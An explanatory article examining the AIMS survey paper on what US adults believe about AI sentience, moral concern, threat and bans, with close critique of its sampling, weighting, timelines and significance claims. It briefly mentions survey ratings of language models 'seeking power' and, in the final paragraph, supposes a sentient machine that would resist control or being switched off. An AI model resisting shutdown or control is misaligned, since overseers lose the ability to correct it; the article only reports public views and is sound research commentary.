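# Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds: what the AIMS survey paper found and what it supports

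## The paper, its survey and its key terms

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* is a 2025 research paper about what adults in the United States believe about minds in AI systems: whether AI can feel, whether it deserves moral concern, how dangerous it is and what governments should do about it. Its authors are Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Aikaterina Manoli, and it appeared in the proceedings of CHI, the leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. All four belong to the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation that has run the survey behind the paper, the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), since 2021. The same team had posted a preprint in July 2024 under the title *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*

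The paper has four research questions. To what extent do people perceive sentience and other mental faculties in AI? How much moral concern do they feel for sentient AI, and how threatened do they feel by AI? Which policies do they support? How soon do they expect sentient AI, and what consequences do they think it will have?

The survey is interesting largely because its first two rounds came before and after several prominent AI events. The first round ended in December 2021, and the second began in April 2023. In mid-2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. Google fired him, and the case set off a worldwide discussion. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and in March 2023 an open letter from academics and executives called for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. Comparing the two rounds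 shows how answers changed over this period, but not which event changed them.

### What the words mean

The survey defined sentience for its respondents as being able to have good or bad experiences, for instance to feel happy or to suffer.

Anthis and colleagues use the word in the same sense, and they take no position on whether any AI system has this capacity or ever could. They argue that believing AI is sentient can have effects whether or not the belief is true. Someone who thinks chatbots can suffer, or expects that future ones will, may trust them too much or too little, or turn against new technology altogether. The survey figures describe such beliefs, so a high percentage is not evidence that AI feels anything.

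The paper's wider term, "digital mind", covers any AI system that appears to have mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion or agency, whether or not it is sentient. Mind perception means attributing such faculties to something, whether or not it has them. Psychologists often sort these faculties into experience (fear, pain, pleasure) and agency (self-control, memory, morality). Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, intentions or emotions to something nonhuman. Overattribution is crediting an AI system with more agency or experience than it has, and underattribution is crediting it with less.

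In this literature, moral concern means believing that an entity's treatment matters for its own sake. Perceived threat is the belief that AI may harm oneself, one's country or future generations. Many respondents held both attitudes at once.

### The three waves

| Wave | Dates | Respondents | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 86 questions |
| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | the same 86 questions |
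| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | a different set of 111 |

These are the preprint's dates; Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary for general readers, has slightly later ones for 2023.

In 2021 the team avoided naming particular systems, such as GPT-3, so that the wording would still make sense years later. By 2023 this had become a drawback, so the Supplement included questions about ChatGPT, large language models, trust in AI companies and artificial general intelligence.

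The repeat questionnaire had one small change, described in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023). In 2021, people asked how many years remain until AI is sentient, or asked a similar question about AI welfare, typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "it has already happened". The 2023 questionnaire swapped these codes. Someone who skimmed the 2021 instructions and typed 0 to mean "now" would have been counted as answering "never", so comparisons of the two years' timelines need a little extra care.

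The team barred anyone who had taken an earlier wave, so the survey can show that average opinion shifted but not that any individual changed their mind. The team also removed people who failed an attention check midway through the survey and excluded them from the analysis.

The researchers defined the main terms at the start of the survey and again at the top of every page where the terms came up. Most of the questions use the phrase "robots/AIs", which is defined very broadly. It covers robots, problem-solving computer programs and "virtual copies of human brains", with or without a body, that "may exist now or in the future". A respondent who agreed that robots/AIs deserve respect may have been thinking of a chatbot, or of a person's mind running on a computer. This difference matters because, when the survey listed eleven kinds of AI separately, respondents showed the most moral concern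 for exact digital copies of human brains. Some questions are limited to AI that exists in the year of the survey, but many are not.

The survey did not define other terms, including "moral circle" and "welfare". In their report on the first wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood these terms. They add that a long questionnaire about sentient AI implies that sentient AI is possible, so people who think it impossible may have accepted the premise in order to give a sensible answer. They also note that answers may reflect survey-takers' general tendency to agree with the statements they are shown.

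### Who answered

All three samples came from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys with companies such as Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo. Recruiters used quotas for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income so that the respondents would resemble the country's population. When the Sentience Institute announced the 2021 data, it acknowledged that recruiters could not fully balance some categories, including income and education.

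The team corrected the remaining imbalance by raking, which gives every respondent a weight. A program adjusts the weights until the sample matches the census on one trait, such as age, and then does the same for gender. Because each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, the program cycles through the traits until the sample matches the census on all of them. In Main 2021, 75% of respondents were white, compared with 71% in the census figures, so white respondents counted for slightly less on average.

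Weighting has a price. When some people count for more than others, the sample carries less information than its headcount suggests. For Main 2021 Pauketat and colleagues calculated a "design effect" of 1.308, meaning that the 1,232 respondents were worth about as much as 942 unweighted ones. For a percentage near 50, the usual 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 942) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points either way. Main 2023 needed less weighting and had an effective sample of 1,109, which gives 2.9 points. The paper's "approximately ±3%" is a fair rounding of both.

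The formula assumes random sampling, though. If every adult has a known chance of selection, the sample differs from the country only by chance, and that difference tends to shrink as the sample grows, which is why the sample size appears under the square root. Nobody knows the chance that a given American joins a survey panel. If people who enjoy filling in online questionnaires also think differently about AI, surveying ten times as many of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Raking helps only where the difference is linked to age, income or another trait used in the weighting.

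The team later ran a test that gives some idea of how large this error might be. In November and December 2024, for the next wave of AIMS, they surveyed 1,099 people from the usual panels (the same number as in Supplement 2023, but a separate sample) and 1,510 from Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, using its "Representative Sample" option. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found statistically significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the usual panels and 57% on Prolific.

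In samples this large, even modest differences are statistically significant, so the 82% figure measures how common differences were, not how large. Average moral concern for AI, on a five-point scale, was 2.94 in the usual panels and 2.51 on Prolific. The nine-point gap on the ban, however, is almost three times the margin of error.

Differences in the traits that the survey measured explain little of the gaps between the two groups' answers. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and much more used to AI. In that group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the others. Pauketat and colleagues used a standard method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to divide each gap into a part that measured traits account for and a remainder. The traits accounted for about 4% of the gap in moral concern. For mind perception, the traits predicted that the Prolific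 respondents would see more mind in AI than the others did, but they saw less.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific is a poor substitute for their usual sample. That is reasonable, since the usual sample matches the census on more traits. But it is an opt-in sample as well, and the test had no random sample to serve as a benchmark. What it found is that two groups of volunteers, each balanced to look like America, can differ by nine points for reasons that nobody measured. A cautious reader should allow any single AIMS percentage a good deal more than three points. Changes between waves stand on somewhat firmer ground, because if the panels lean the same way each time, the lean cancels out in the comparison. (The chance error is bigger for a change, about 4.3 points between the two main waves, since both ends of the comparison are uncertain.)

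### Scoring agreement

Most of the moral and policy questions consist of a statement and six possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "no opinion" option at the end. The team calculates agreement as the share of respondents who chose "strongly agree", "agree" or "somewhat agree", excluding those who chose "no opinion".

In 2021, 37.2% of US adults who had an opinion agreed with granting legal rights to sentient AI. Across the nine items in that group, an average of 18.3% of respondents had no opinion. If the legal-rights item was typical, about 30% of all respondents supported legal rights, 51% opposed them and the rest had no opinion. The item's own "no opinion" share may have been different, but anything from 10% to 25% would put support between 28% and 33%. In the abstract of the published paper, Anthis and colleagues give the 2023 equivalent, 38%,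 without mentioning that it excludes people with no opinion.

Dropping 18% of respondents also reduces Main 2021's effective sample size to about 770 and raises its margin of error to 3.5 points.

For the index scores, which average several related items, the team instead kept people with no opinion and placed them at the neutral midpoint. Pauketat and colleagues explain that such people might differ systematically from the rest, so leaving them out could bias the estimates. That is a good argument, and it also applies to the percentages, which do leave them out.

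To test for changes over time, Anthis and colleagues compared the average answer to each question instead of the percentage agreeing, because a percentage loses the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". At the usual threshold, about five in every hundred such comparisons will look significant by chance even if nothing has changed. The team therefore applied a false discovery rate correction, a stricter test that limits the expected share of chance findings among the significant results, in this case to 10%. The number of significant changes still depends on the analysis. In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues found that nine of 93 comparisons between the main waves remained significant after a correction of this kind, while Anthis and colleagues count more than nine in the preprint, using the same data.

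### What "surprisingly high" means

Anthis and colleagues call several of their results surprisingly high, meaning that they were above the range researchers had predicted. Before the first wave, four researchers wrote down a range for each of 82 of the 86 questions that they were 80% sure would contain the result. They preregistered these ranges by lodging them in a public archive before they had any results. Few earlier polls had covered the subject, so there was little else to compare the results with.

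If the researchers judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the actual result. In the preprint, the team write that approximately 80% did. When the Sentience Institute released the data, it gave a lower count of 53 out of 77 items (69%), with 18 underestimates and 6 overestimates. Well-judged ranges would have missed about 15 items, seven or eight on each side. The number of overestimates is roughly in line with that, but there were more than twice as many underestimates as expected. The researchers did guess too low, although many of the questions overlap, so the 18 misses are not independent.

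The benchmark is also less reliable than it looks because the four researchers defined "agreement" differently. Two counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and two did not. Pauketat and colleagues compare the results only with the ranges from the two who did, so "surprisingly high" on the agreement questions means higher than those two researchers expected.

Agreement with seven of the nine general statements of moral concern in Main 2021 fell within the range the researchers had predicted. They underestimated agreement with the other two. The biggest miss was on the statement that the welfare of robots/AIs is among today's most important social issues, where they predicted 7–20% agreement and got 30.3%. They also predicted 53–80% agreement with a statement condemning blackmail by threats against a robot or AI that the victim cares about, and got 87.6%, though that statement is arguably about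 the people involved.

Outside forecasters made much the same error. In March 2022, before the results were public, the institute put five of the questions to users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and they guessed too low on four. According to Sentience Institute figures, the median forecast was 14.8% support for legal rights, about half the reduced figure of 30%, and 24.4% support for a ban on developing sentience in AI, compared with 57.7% in the survey. Only 30 people answered the first question and 35 the second. Forecasters guessed too high only on the share of adults who think AI could ever be sentient, at 38.6% compared with 34.8% in the survey.

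## Do people think AI is sentient now, and when do they expect it?

AIMS measures belief in AI minds in several ways. Respondents rate on a sliding scale how far AI has faculties such as emotion, say whether they think any existing AI is sentient, and estimate when sentient AI will arrive. The same public can look credulous or sceptical depending on which of these results a writer quotes.

### Ratings of mental faculties

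In both main waves, respondents rated the robots and AIs of that year on four faculties, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Supplement 2023 put the same four questions to a different sample about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues report these averages:

| Faculty | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
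| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

The 36.5 is an average position on the scale, not the share of Americans who believe that AI has feelings. The average would be about the same if every respondent had chosen a number around 36, with no firm believers among them, as if 36.5% had chosen 100 and everyone else 0. The question's wording ("to what extent") also makes a low number ambiguous. Someone who picks 30 may think that AI has faint feelings, may think there is some chance it has real ones, or may have no idea and have settled on a point somewhere below the middle.

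Anthis and colleagues describe all four increases between 2021 and 2023 as significant, but the evidence is much stronger for analytical thinking than for the other three. For feelings, they report p < 0.001, meaning that a change this large would appear less than once in a thousand tries if opinion had stayed the same. But the standard errors printed beside the averages (0.870 and 0.919), which measure chance error, suggest weaker evidence. In a simple comparison, the 2.8-point rise is about 2.2 times its own standard error, which gives a p-value near 0.03. The paper used a regression, and its details may explain the difference. In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues named only analytical thinking as an example of the faculties behind the rise.

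Scores on a second scale did not change. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, items such as how far the average robot has consciousness (3.23 in 2023) and how far the average AI has intentions (4.04). The two scales don't contradict each other, because a respondent impressed by a new chatbot had no particular reason to change an answer about the average robot. Still, whether perceived mind grew depends on which scale is used.

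The lower ratings for language models are a little surprising, since these systems were so widely discussed in 2023. The survey's wording may explain the difference. People asked about "robots/AIs" could picture the most lifelike machine they could think of, while the survey introduced language models as "algorithms that can recognize, summarize, and generate text".

Respondents to the Supplement also rated language models on faculties related to agency, with wording taken from AI safety research. Friendliness towards humans had the highest rating, 51.4, and was the only one of these above the midpoint. The others were situational awareness (46.3), keeping to goals that are safe for humans (45.7), self-control (45.0), seeking power (44.1), having their own motivations (42.8), upholding human values (42.2), understanding human values (41.7), deciding their own goals (41.6) and self-awareness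 (41.1).

Anthis and colleagues conclude that people more readily credit language models with cooperation than with self-awareness or independent goals. The highest and lowest ratings fit that conclusion, but people rated power-seeking above upholding human values, and all the ratings except friendliness fall within about five points of each other. Many respondents probably had no settled view, since they rated such different traits so similarly, just below the middle of the scale.

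### Yes, no or not sure

Every wave also asked whether any robots or AIs that currently exist are sentient. In Main 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. (The preprint's text has 24.2% for "no", evidently a slip, since its chart has 42% and the three shares must add up to 100.)

| Sample | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Main 2023 | 19% | 42% | 39% |
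| Supplement 2023 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| 2024, usual panels | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| 2024, Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% |

The 2024 rows come from the comparison of panels by Pauketat and colleagues, who give these shares unweighted.

A year before ChatGPT came out, nearly a fifth of Americans said that sentient AI existed, and about the same share said so two years after its release. The share may have risen slightly within the margin of error, but not by much. Comșa (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, cites AIMS in the overview *AI and Consciousness* as one of the studies that reveal a "growing public readiness" to see consciousness in current technology. Most of those studies measured opinion only once, so they can't show growth. AIMS repeated its question, and the share answering yes stayed flat. The modest rise in the 0–100 ratings better supports the claim of growth, since people can raise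 a rating by a few points without being ready to say yes.

It is also unclear which machines the believers had in mind. In the Supplement's question about ChatGPT, 10% of respondents said it was sentient, 53% said it was not and 36% were unsure. In the same sample, 20% said that some existing AI was sentient, so at least half of that group did not say ChatGPT was. They may have been thinking of a robot from a news story or something in a laboratory. Some may have answered at random. If one in ten respondents had chosen randomly among the three options, they would have accounted for about three of the 19 percentage points of yes answers in Main 2023.

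In Main 2023, 25.6% of people aged up to 35 said that sentient AI exists, compared with 10.7% of people aged 55 or over. The younger group had roughly 300 people and the older group about 450, so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about six points and is too large to be chance. But the older group was no more certain overall, since 41.4% of them chose "not sure", compared with 36.1% of the younger group.

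Familiarity with AI may instead make people less likely to think that sentient AI already exists. The 2024 Prolific respondents had far more experience of AI than the usual panels and were less likely to hold that belief, but they were more likely to think that sentient AI could exist one day (41% against 35%). Someone who uses chatbots every day might well hold both views, but the two groups differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of experience.

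### When people expect it

Respondents guessed how many years remain until robots/AIs are sentient. They could also answer that AI is sentient already or never will be. In Main 2023, 20.0% chose "already" and 10.0% chose "never". The much-quoted median of five years is calculated with "already" as zero years and without the "never" answers. Among people who gave a future date, the median was ten years.

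Excluding the "never" answers makes the median date only somewhat earlier. Of all respondents, 20% said AI was already sentient, and half of the 70% who gave a future date put it within ten years. About 55% therefore thought sentient AI already existed or would exist within a decade, so the median including the "never" answers falls between five and ten years.

The lack of a "not sure" option probably matters more. On a separate question in the same wave, 38.2% said that AI could one day be sentient, 23.8% said that it never could and 38.0% were unsure. Those who were unsure still had to give an answer when asked for a date. Since only 10.0% answered "never" to the date question, at least 13.8% of respondents said that sentient AI was impossible on one question but didn't answer "never" on the other. Some of them may have entered a very large number to mean "never". Pauketat and colleagues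 had already noted in their 2022 report that people seem less uncertain, and expect sentient AI earlier, when a question requires a number.

The Supplement also included questions about when three more milestones would happen, and the medians again exclude "never" answers. The median estimate was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. General intelligence usually means roughly human ability across most kinds of task, so it is hard to see why it would arrive three years before human-level AI. It is also hard to see why AI far beyond human ability would arrive as soon as AI that matches it. The survey did not define these terms, and respondents may not have been drawing the distinctions that specialists draw.

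The two-year forecast from mid-2023 pointed to mid-2025, and the five-year forecasts point to 2028. AI has become far more capable since 2023. As of late 2026, one can fairly say that the two-year forecast came true under a modest definition of general intelligence, though someone with a stricter definition could deny it.

It may never be possible to check the forecast of sentience. Comșa reports that most experts doubt that current AI is conscious, are less firm about future AI and have no accepted theory of consciousness. Developers also train AI systems in how to answer questions about their own sentience, so the systems' answers, including denials, are poor evidence either way.

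AIMS respondents also used a scale from 1 to 5 to predict what a world with widespread sentient AI would be like. They thought it most likely that AIs would be subjects in scientific and medical research (3.46) and that humans would exploit AIs' labour (3.23), and least likely that humans would treat AIs cruelly (2.79). Anthis and colleagues write that people expect the protection of sentient AI to be an important social issue, but the average on the item about welfare as a social issue was 2.94, slightly below the middle of the scale.

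### Did the timelines shorten?

In the preprint's abstract, Anthis and colleagues describe expected timelines as "shortening", and they report p < 0.001 for the change since 2021. The figures are hard to reconcile. The preprint gives a median of five years for 2021, the same as its headline figure for 2023. In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues give medians of 10 years for 2021 and five for 2023, yet describe the drop as three years and not statistically significant. In a later summary, the Sentience Institute mentions significantly shorter timelines on two questions but does not name them.

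Different ways of counting may be part of the problem. The p-value is for the median among people who gave a future date. That median was ten years in 2023, and the paper has no matching figure for 2021. Counting the "already" answers as zero lowers the 2023 median to five years. The 2023 answers alone can therefore produce both ten and five, the numbers that Pauketat and colleagues give for the two years. However, they state the same counting rule for each year, and the match may be a coincidence.

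The swapped answer codes are a bigger worry. In 2021, 0 meant "never", so anyone who typed it to mean "now" was excluded from the median. The team flipped the 2021 values when cleaning the data, but that could not correct answers entered with the wrong code.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten people answer, three of them with "already". In order, their answers are

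0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100.

The two middle answers are both 10, so the median is 10 years. Now suppose that all three believers typed the wrong code and count as "never". Seven answers remain,

5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100,

and the median is 20. The expected date has moved by ten years although everyone believes exactly what they did before. The 2023 codes invite the opposite slip, in which someone types 0 for "no chance" and enters the data as "already". Both mistakes would make timelines look shorter in 2023 than in 2021.

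Such mistakes may have distorted the real comparison, though the published figures don't show how many people made them. Anthis and colleagues report that the shares answering "already" and "never" also changed significantly between the waves. In 2023, the "already" share (20.0%) was close, as it should be, to the share who said yes to the plain question about present sentience (18.8%). The plain question used no numerical codes, and its yes share had barely changed since 2021. The codes are therefore the most likely explanation for the change in the "already" share. The data are public, so anyone could check how many people in 2021 said that sentient AI exists and then typed the code for "never".

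The question about how likely sentient AI is within the next 100 years gives better evidence that expectations changed, because it has no special codes. The average answer in 2023 was 64.1%, significantly higher than in 2021, and this was one of nine changes in the 2023 report that remained significant after correction. Americans apparently became more confident that sentient AI will arrive within 100 years, but it is unproven whether they also came to expect it sooner.

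### What other surveys found

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their subject was subjective experience, the ability to experience the world from a single point of view. This covers perceiving as well as pleasure and pain, so it is a wider notion than sentience in AIMS. These were the median probabilities that an AI system with subjective experience exists by each date:

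| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (time of survey) | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The public's median probability of 5% for 2024 is compatible with the 17–19% who said yes in the main AIMS waves. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and the average was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Both surveys could come out as they did if most people see almost no chance that AI has experiences and about one in six are fairly convinced that it does.

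The forecasts conflict. Dreksler and colleagues instead asked some respondents to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level. For a 50% chance, the median answer in both groups was 2050, 26 years away, compared with a median of five years in AIMS. The surveys' different treatment of "never" can't explain this gap. Dreksler and colleagues did not offer "never" in that version of the question, which they think may have made the dates earlier, and the AIMS median is still ten years or less when its "never" answers are included.

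The form of the question is a more likely cause. AIMS respondents had to give a single guess in the middle of a long questionnaire about sentient AI, while a probability lets people express doubt. The public had plenty of doubt, giving a median 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10% among researchers. The probabilities are a better guide to what Americans expect, and "five years" is best read as a quick guess.

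Experts also think digital minds are less likely to arrive soon than the AIMS median suggests. *Caviola and Saad* surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy and forecasting, and the experts' median estimate was a 20% chance of digital minds by 2030, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026).

Other studies report much higher figures for belief in AI consciousness because they set a lower bar. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports on a survey of 300 US citizens who read a short description of ChatGPT and judged its mental states. The researchers counted 67% as attributing some possibility of self-awareness or consciousness to it, which is a much weaker claim than the headline suggests. In the AIMS Supplement, 46% either called ChatGPT sentient or were unsure, but only the 10% who said yes would fit such a headline. A study by Scott and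 colleagues that Comșa cites set the bar even lower, and a majority credited even a robot vacuum cleaner with at least some degree of consciousness.

All these figures predate 2025. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a further AIMS wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results from them. Beliefs may well have changed since, and one finding by Dreksler and colleagues suggests how they could. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such majority among AI researchers for any of these tasks. Someone who holds the public's view and then meets an AI that does one of these tasks well has to either give up that view or conclude that the AI has experiences.

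## Moral concern, fear and support for bans

Only about a fifth of respondents think that sentient AI already exists, but most of the survey's moral questions don't depend on that belief. Someone who thinks machines will never be sentient can still agree that a sentient machine would deserve respect. The paper's best-known moral figures measure this concern for hypothetical sentient machines. Questions about AI in general, about particular machines such as cleaning robots, or about protective laws mostly produced lower numbers.

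### Concern in principle and in practice

In Main 2023, Anthis and colleagues found that 71.1% of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, while 37.7% supported granting it legal rights. The 2021 results, as Pauketat and colleagues reported them, show how agreement changed from one statement to the next:

| Statement about sentient AI | Agreement, 2021 |
|---|---|
| It deserves protection from people who enjoy hurting it | 81.6% |
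| It is right to protect it from vindictive or retaliatory punishment | 75.8% |
| It deserves respect | 74.9% |
| Physically damaging it without its consent is wrong | 67.8% |
| Welfare standards should protect it | 59.0% |
| It belongs in the moral circle | 48.3% |
| It should have legal rights | 37.2% |

Support was strongest for statements that required no sacrifice from respondents. The most strongly supported statement is also partly a judgement on sadists, whom people can condemn without caring much about the machine. Respondents showed little willingness to join a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AI.

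In the same wave, 80.1% agreed that AI should be subservient to humans. Even allowing for people with no opinion, at least about three in ten respondents must have agreed with both this statement and the one about respect. For them, respect probably means treating AI decently as a subordinate, not as an equal.

Respondents also rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of AI, using a five-point scale. In Main 2023, exact digital copies of human brains had the highest average rating (3.43) and video game characters had the lowest (2.46). The differences are real but modest. Pauketat and colleagues calculate that the kind of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings.

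Concern tended to be higher for AIs that people saw as more connected to humans, but connection can't fully explain the differences. In 2021, respondents rated AI personal assistants as more connected to humans than exact digital copies of animals (3.74 against 3.08), but in 2023 the two received about the same moral concern. Perhaps the copies' resemblance to living creatures made up for their weaker connection to humans.

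Respondents showed much more moral concern for real animals than for any AI. In both main waves, support for including sentient AI in the moral circle was well below support for including animals or the environment. People who were more concerned about one of the three tended to be more concerned about the others, and vegans showed more concern for AI than people on other diets. Pauketat and colleagues found in 2021 that people who read or watched more about AI, including science fiction and news, scored higher on five of the six indices of moral consideration. Owning an AI device made no significant difference. These are correlations, so people who already cared about AI may have sought out more stories about it.

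In the Supplement, 67.9% of respondents agreed that if large language models develop the capacity to suffer, people should avoid causing them unnecessary suffering. Only 10% of the same sample thought ChatGPT was sentient, so most of those who agreed were accepting a principle for the future, not saying that present chatbots need protection.

The word "unnecessary" makes the principle easier to accept. Almost everyone opposes unnecessary suffering in farm animals, but people disagree sharply about which suffering is necessary. Pauketat and colleagues worry in their 2023 report that people might one day acknowledge that AIs are sentient and still deny them legal and social protection, as they do with farmed animals.

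### What the word "sentient" adds

The Supplement repeated several of the moral statements without the word "sentient", so that they applied to all robots and AIs. Agreement was lower each time:

| Statement | Sentient AI (Main 2023) | All AI (Supplement 2023) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deserves respect | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.4 points |
| AI should have legal rights | 37.7% | 26.8% | 10.9 points |

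Across all the paired statements, the gap ranged from 2.8 to 18.9 points. This suggests that people care more about an AI if they know it can feel. If so, respondents noticed the definition of sentience and took it into account, which is reassuring for the survey as a whole.

However, this comparison is weaker than an experiment that randomly assigned people in one sample to one wording or the other. Two samples answered two different questionnaires, so other differences between the samples or the questionnaires could have contributed to the gap.

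Main 2023 and the Supplement included the same question, with identical wording, about a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Support was 61.5% in Main 2023 and 69.5% in the Supplement. Chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point gap, and a sudden change in public opinion is unlikely because the two waves were only weeks apart. The Supplement's many questions about advanced AI and the companies building it may have made people more cautious, or its sample may have been more cautious to begin with.

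Differences between the samples and questionnaires could therefore account for all of a 2.8-point gap. The 15-point gap on respect is hard to explain without some effect of the word "sentient", but the 11-point gap on legal rights is only a little larger than the eight-point gap on the ban. Subtracting eight points from each gap would not reliably isolate the effect of the word, because whatever raised support for a ban may have affected moral concern by a different amount, or even in the opposite direction.

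The comparison might also understate the effect, because the survey defined "robots/AIs" so broadly that some people who answered about "all AI" were probably picturing sentient ones.

A majority agreed that AI deserves respect even when the question didn't use the word "sentient". Some may have meant only that people should be polite to chatbots or avoid smashing robots. Someone can hold either view without believing that the machine has interests of its own.

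### Perceived threat and bans

Respondents were also afraid of AI, and more so in 2023 than in 2021. Agreement that AI may be harmful to future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. In 2021, 64.5% thought AI may be harmful to people in the United States, and fewer thought it may harm them personally. These statements are easy to agree with, since someone can think almost any powerful technology "may be harmful" without being especially worried about it. But the wording was the same in both years, so it can't explain the rise. The increase in perceived threat was significant in both the paper and the 2023 report, making it one of the best-supported changes in the survey.

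According to *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, Sentience Institute's press release about the 2023 results, only 23% of people trusted AI companies to put safety before profits. Only 27% trusted an AI's creators to keep control of its current and future versions.

Most respondents with an opinion favoured far-reaching bans. In the Supplement, 62.9% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The paper's abstract reports 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, a figure that also comes from the Supplement. But the abstract takes its figures for respect and legal rights from Main 2023, where support for a ban on sentient AI was 61.5%. A reader would naturally assume that the abstract's figures all describe the same respondents.

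The lower figure is the one to compare with 2021 because it comes from the same questionnaire. On that questionnaire, support rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.1005, just above the paper's limit of 0.10, so the rise did not count as significant. A p-value of 0.0995 would have been only slightly stronger evidence of a rise. Support in the usual panels reached 66% in 2024, which is better evidence because a rise of eight points in three years is well beyond the chance error of about five points.

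### Did moral concern rise?

Anthis and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that moral concern increased significantly between 2021 and 2023. The Sentience Institute reports significant increases in both moral concern and support for banning sentience-related technologies in its press release. But in their 2023 report on the same two waves, Pauketat and colleagues call public opinion "largely consistent" with 2021, because only nine of 93 comparisons showed a significant change.

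| Measure | 2021 | Main 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| Sentient AI should have legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% |
| Concern for digital copies of human brains (out of 5) | 3.33 | 3.43 |
| Concern for video game characters (out of 5) | 2.46 | 2.46 |

The increase the paper reports is in an index that averages the ratings for the eleven kinds of AI and leaves out the general statements about sentient AI. Agreement with two of those statements fell by nearly four points, though neither fall was statistically significant. The abstract's examples of moral concern are the 71% who agreed that sentient AI should be treated with respect, which was one of the two figures that fell, and the 38% who supported legal rights, which had hardly changed.

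Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between an index and its components. Single ratings are noisy, and averaging eleven of them cancels some of the noise, so an index can show a significant rise when most of its components, tested separately, do not. In the 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues name only animal-like companion robots as having gained significantly more concern. The press release's claim about bans may also be based on an index, which combines support for bans on AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.

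The correction for multiple comparisons matters as well. In its usual form, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a different limit. The limit for the result in place k, out of m comparisons, is

(k ÷ m) × the tolerated share of false discoveries.

Suppose the tenth-smallest p-value among 93 comparisons is 0.008. This result fails if the analyst tolerates 5% false discoveries, because the limit is 10 ÷ 93 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005, but it passes at the 10% used in the paper, where the limit is about 0.011. If it ranked tenth among only 40 comparisons, it would pass even at 5%, because the limit would be 0.0125. Researchers can therefore analyze the same answers correctly and still reach different conclusions.

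The moral results are better described as "largely consistent." Concern for particular kinds of AI may have risen slightly, by about a tenth of a point for digital brains, but it did not rise for video game characters. There is no good evidence that Americans became more willing to include sentient AI in the moral circle, treat it with respect or give it legal rights.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest in the 2023 report that fear and moral consideration might trade off, because perceived threat rose while support for protecting sentient AI declined slightly. They present this as speculation, and the evidence for it is weak because the decline could be due to chance and nobody can tell whether the people who grew more afraid were the ones who came to care less.

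### Wanting both a ban and protections

Many respondents must have both supported a ban on sentient AI and agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. These views are compatible, because a person can oppose creating sentient AI and still want it to be treated well if someone creates it. Similarly, people who want breeders to stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe can still want good care for the existing ones.

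In that example, concern for the dogs is the reason for the ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a comparable argument about AI in 2021, when he called for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial conscious experience or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that such systems would suffer, and that developers could copy them in enormous numbers, so the suffering could be vast before anyone recognised it. On this view, the safest way to protect these beings is not to create them until people know much more. Pauketat and colleagues drew partly on Metzinger's proposal when they designed their index of caution about sentient AI.

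The more familiar reason for a ban is danger to humans. Someone who thinks a sentient machine would resist control might want to prevent anyone from building one, even if they don't care how it feels. That person could still oppose torturing one, but would have good reason to refuse it legal rights, because rights might make it harder to switch off.

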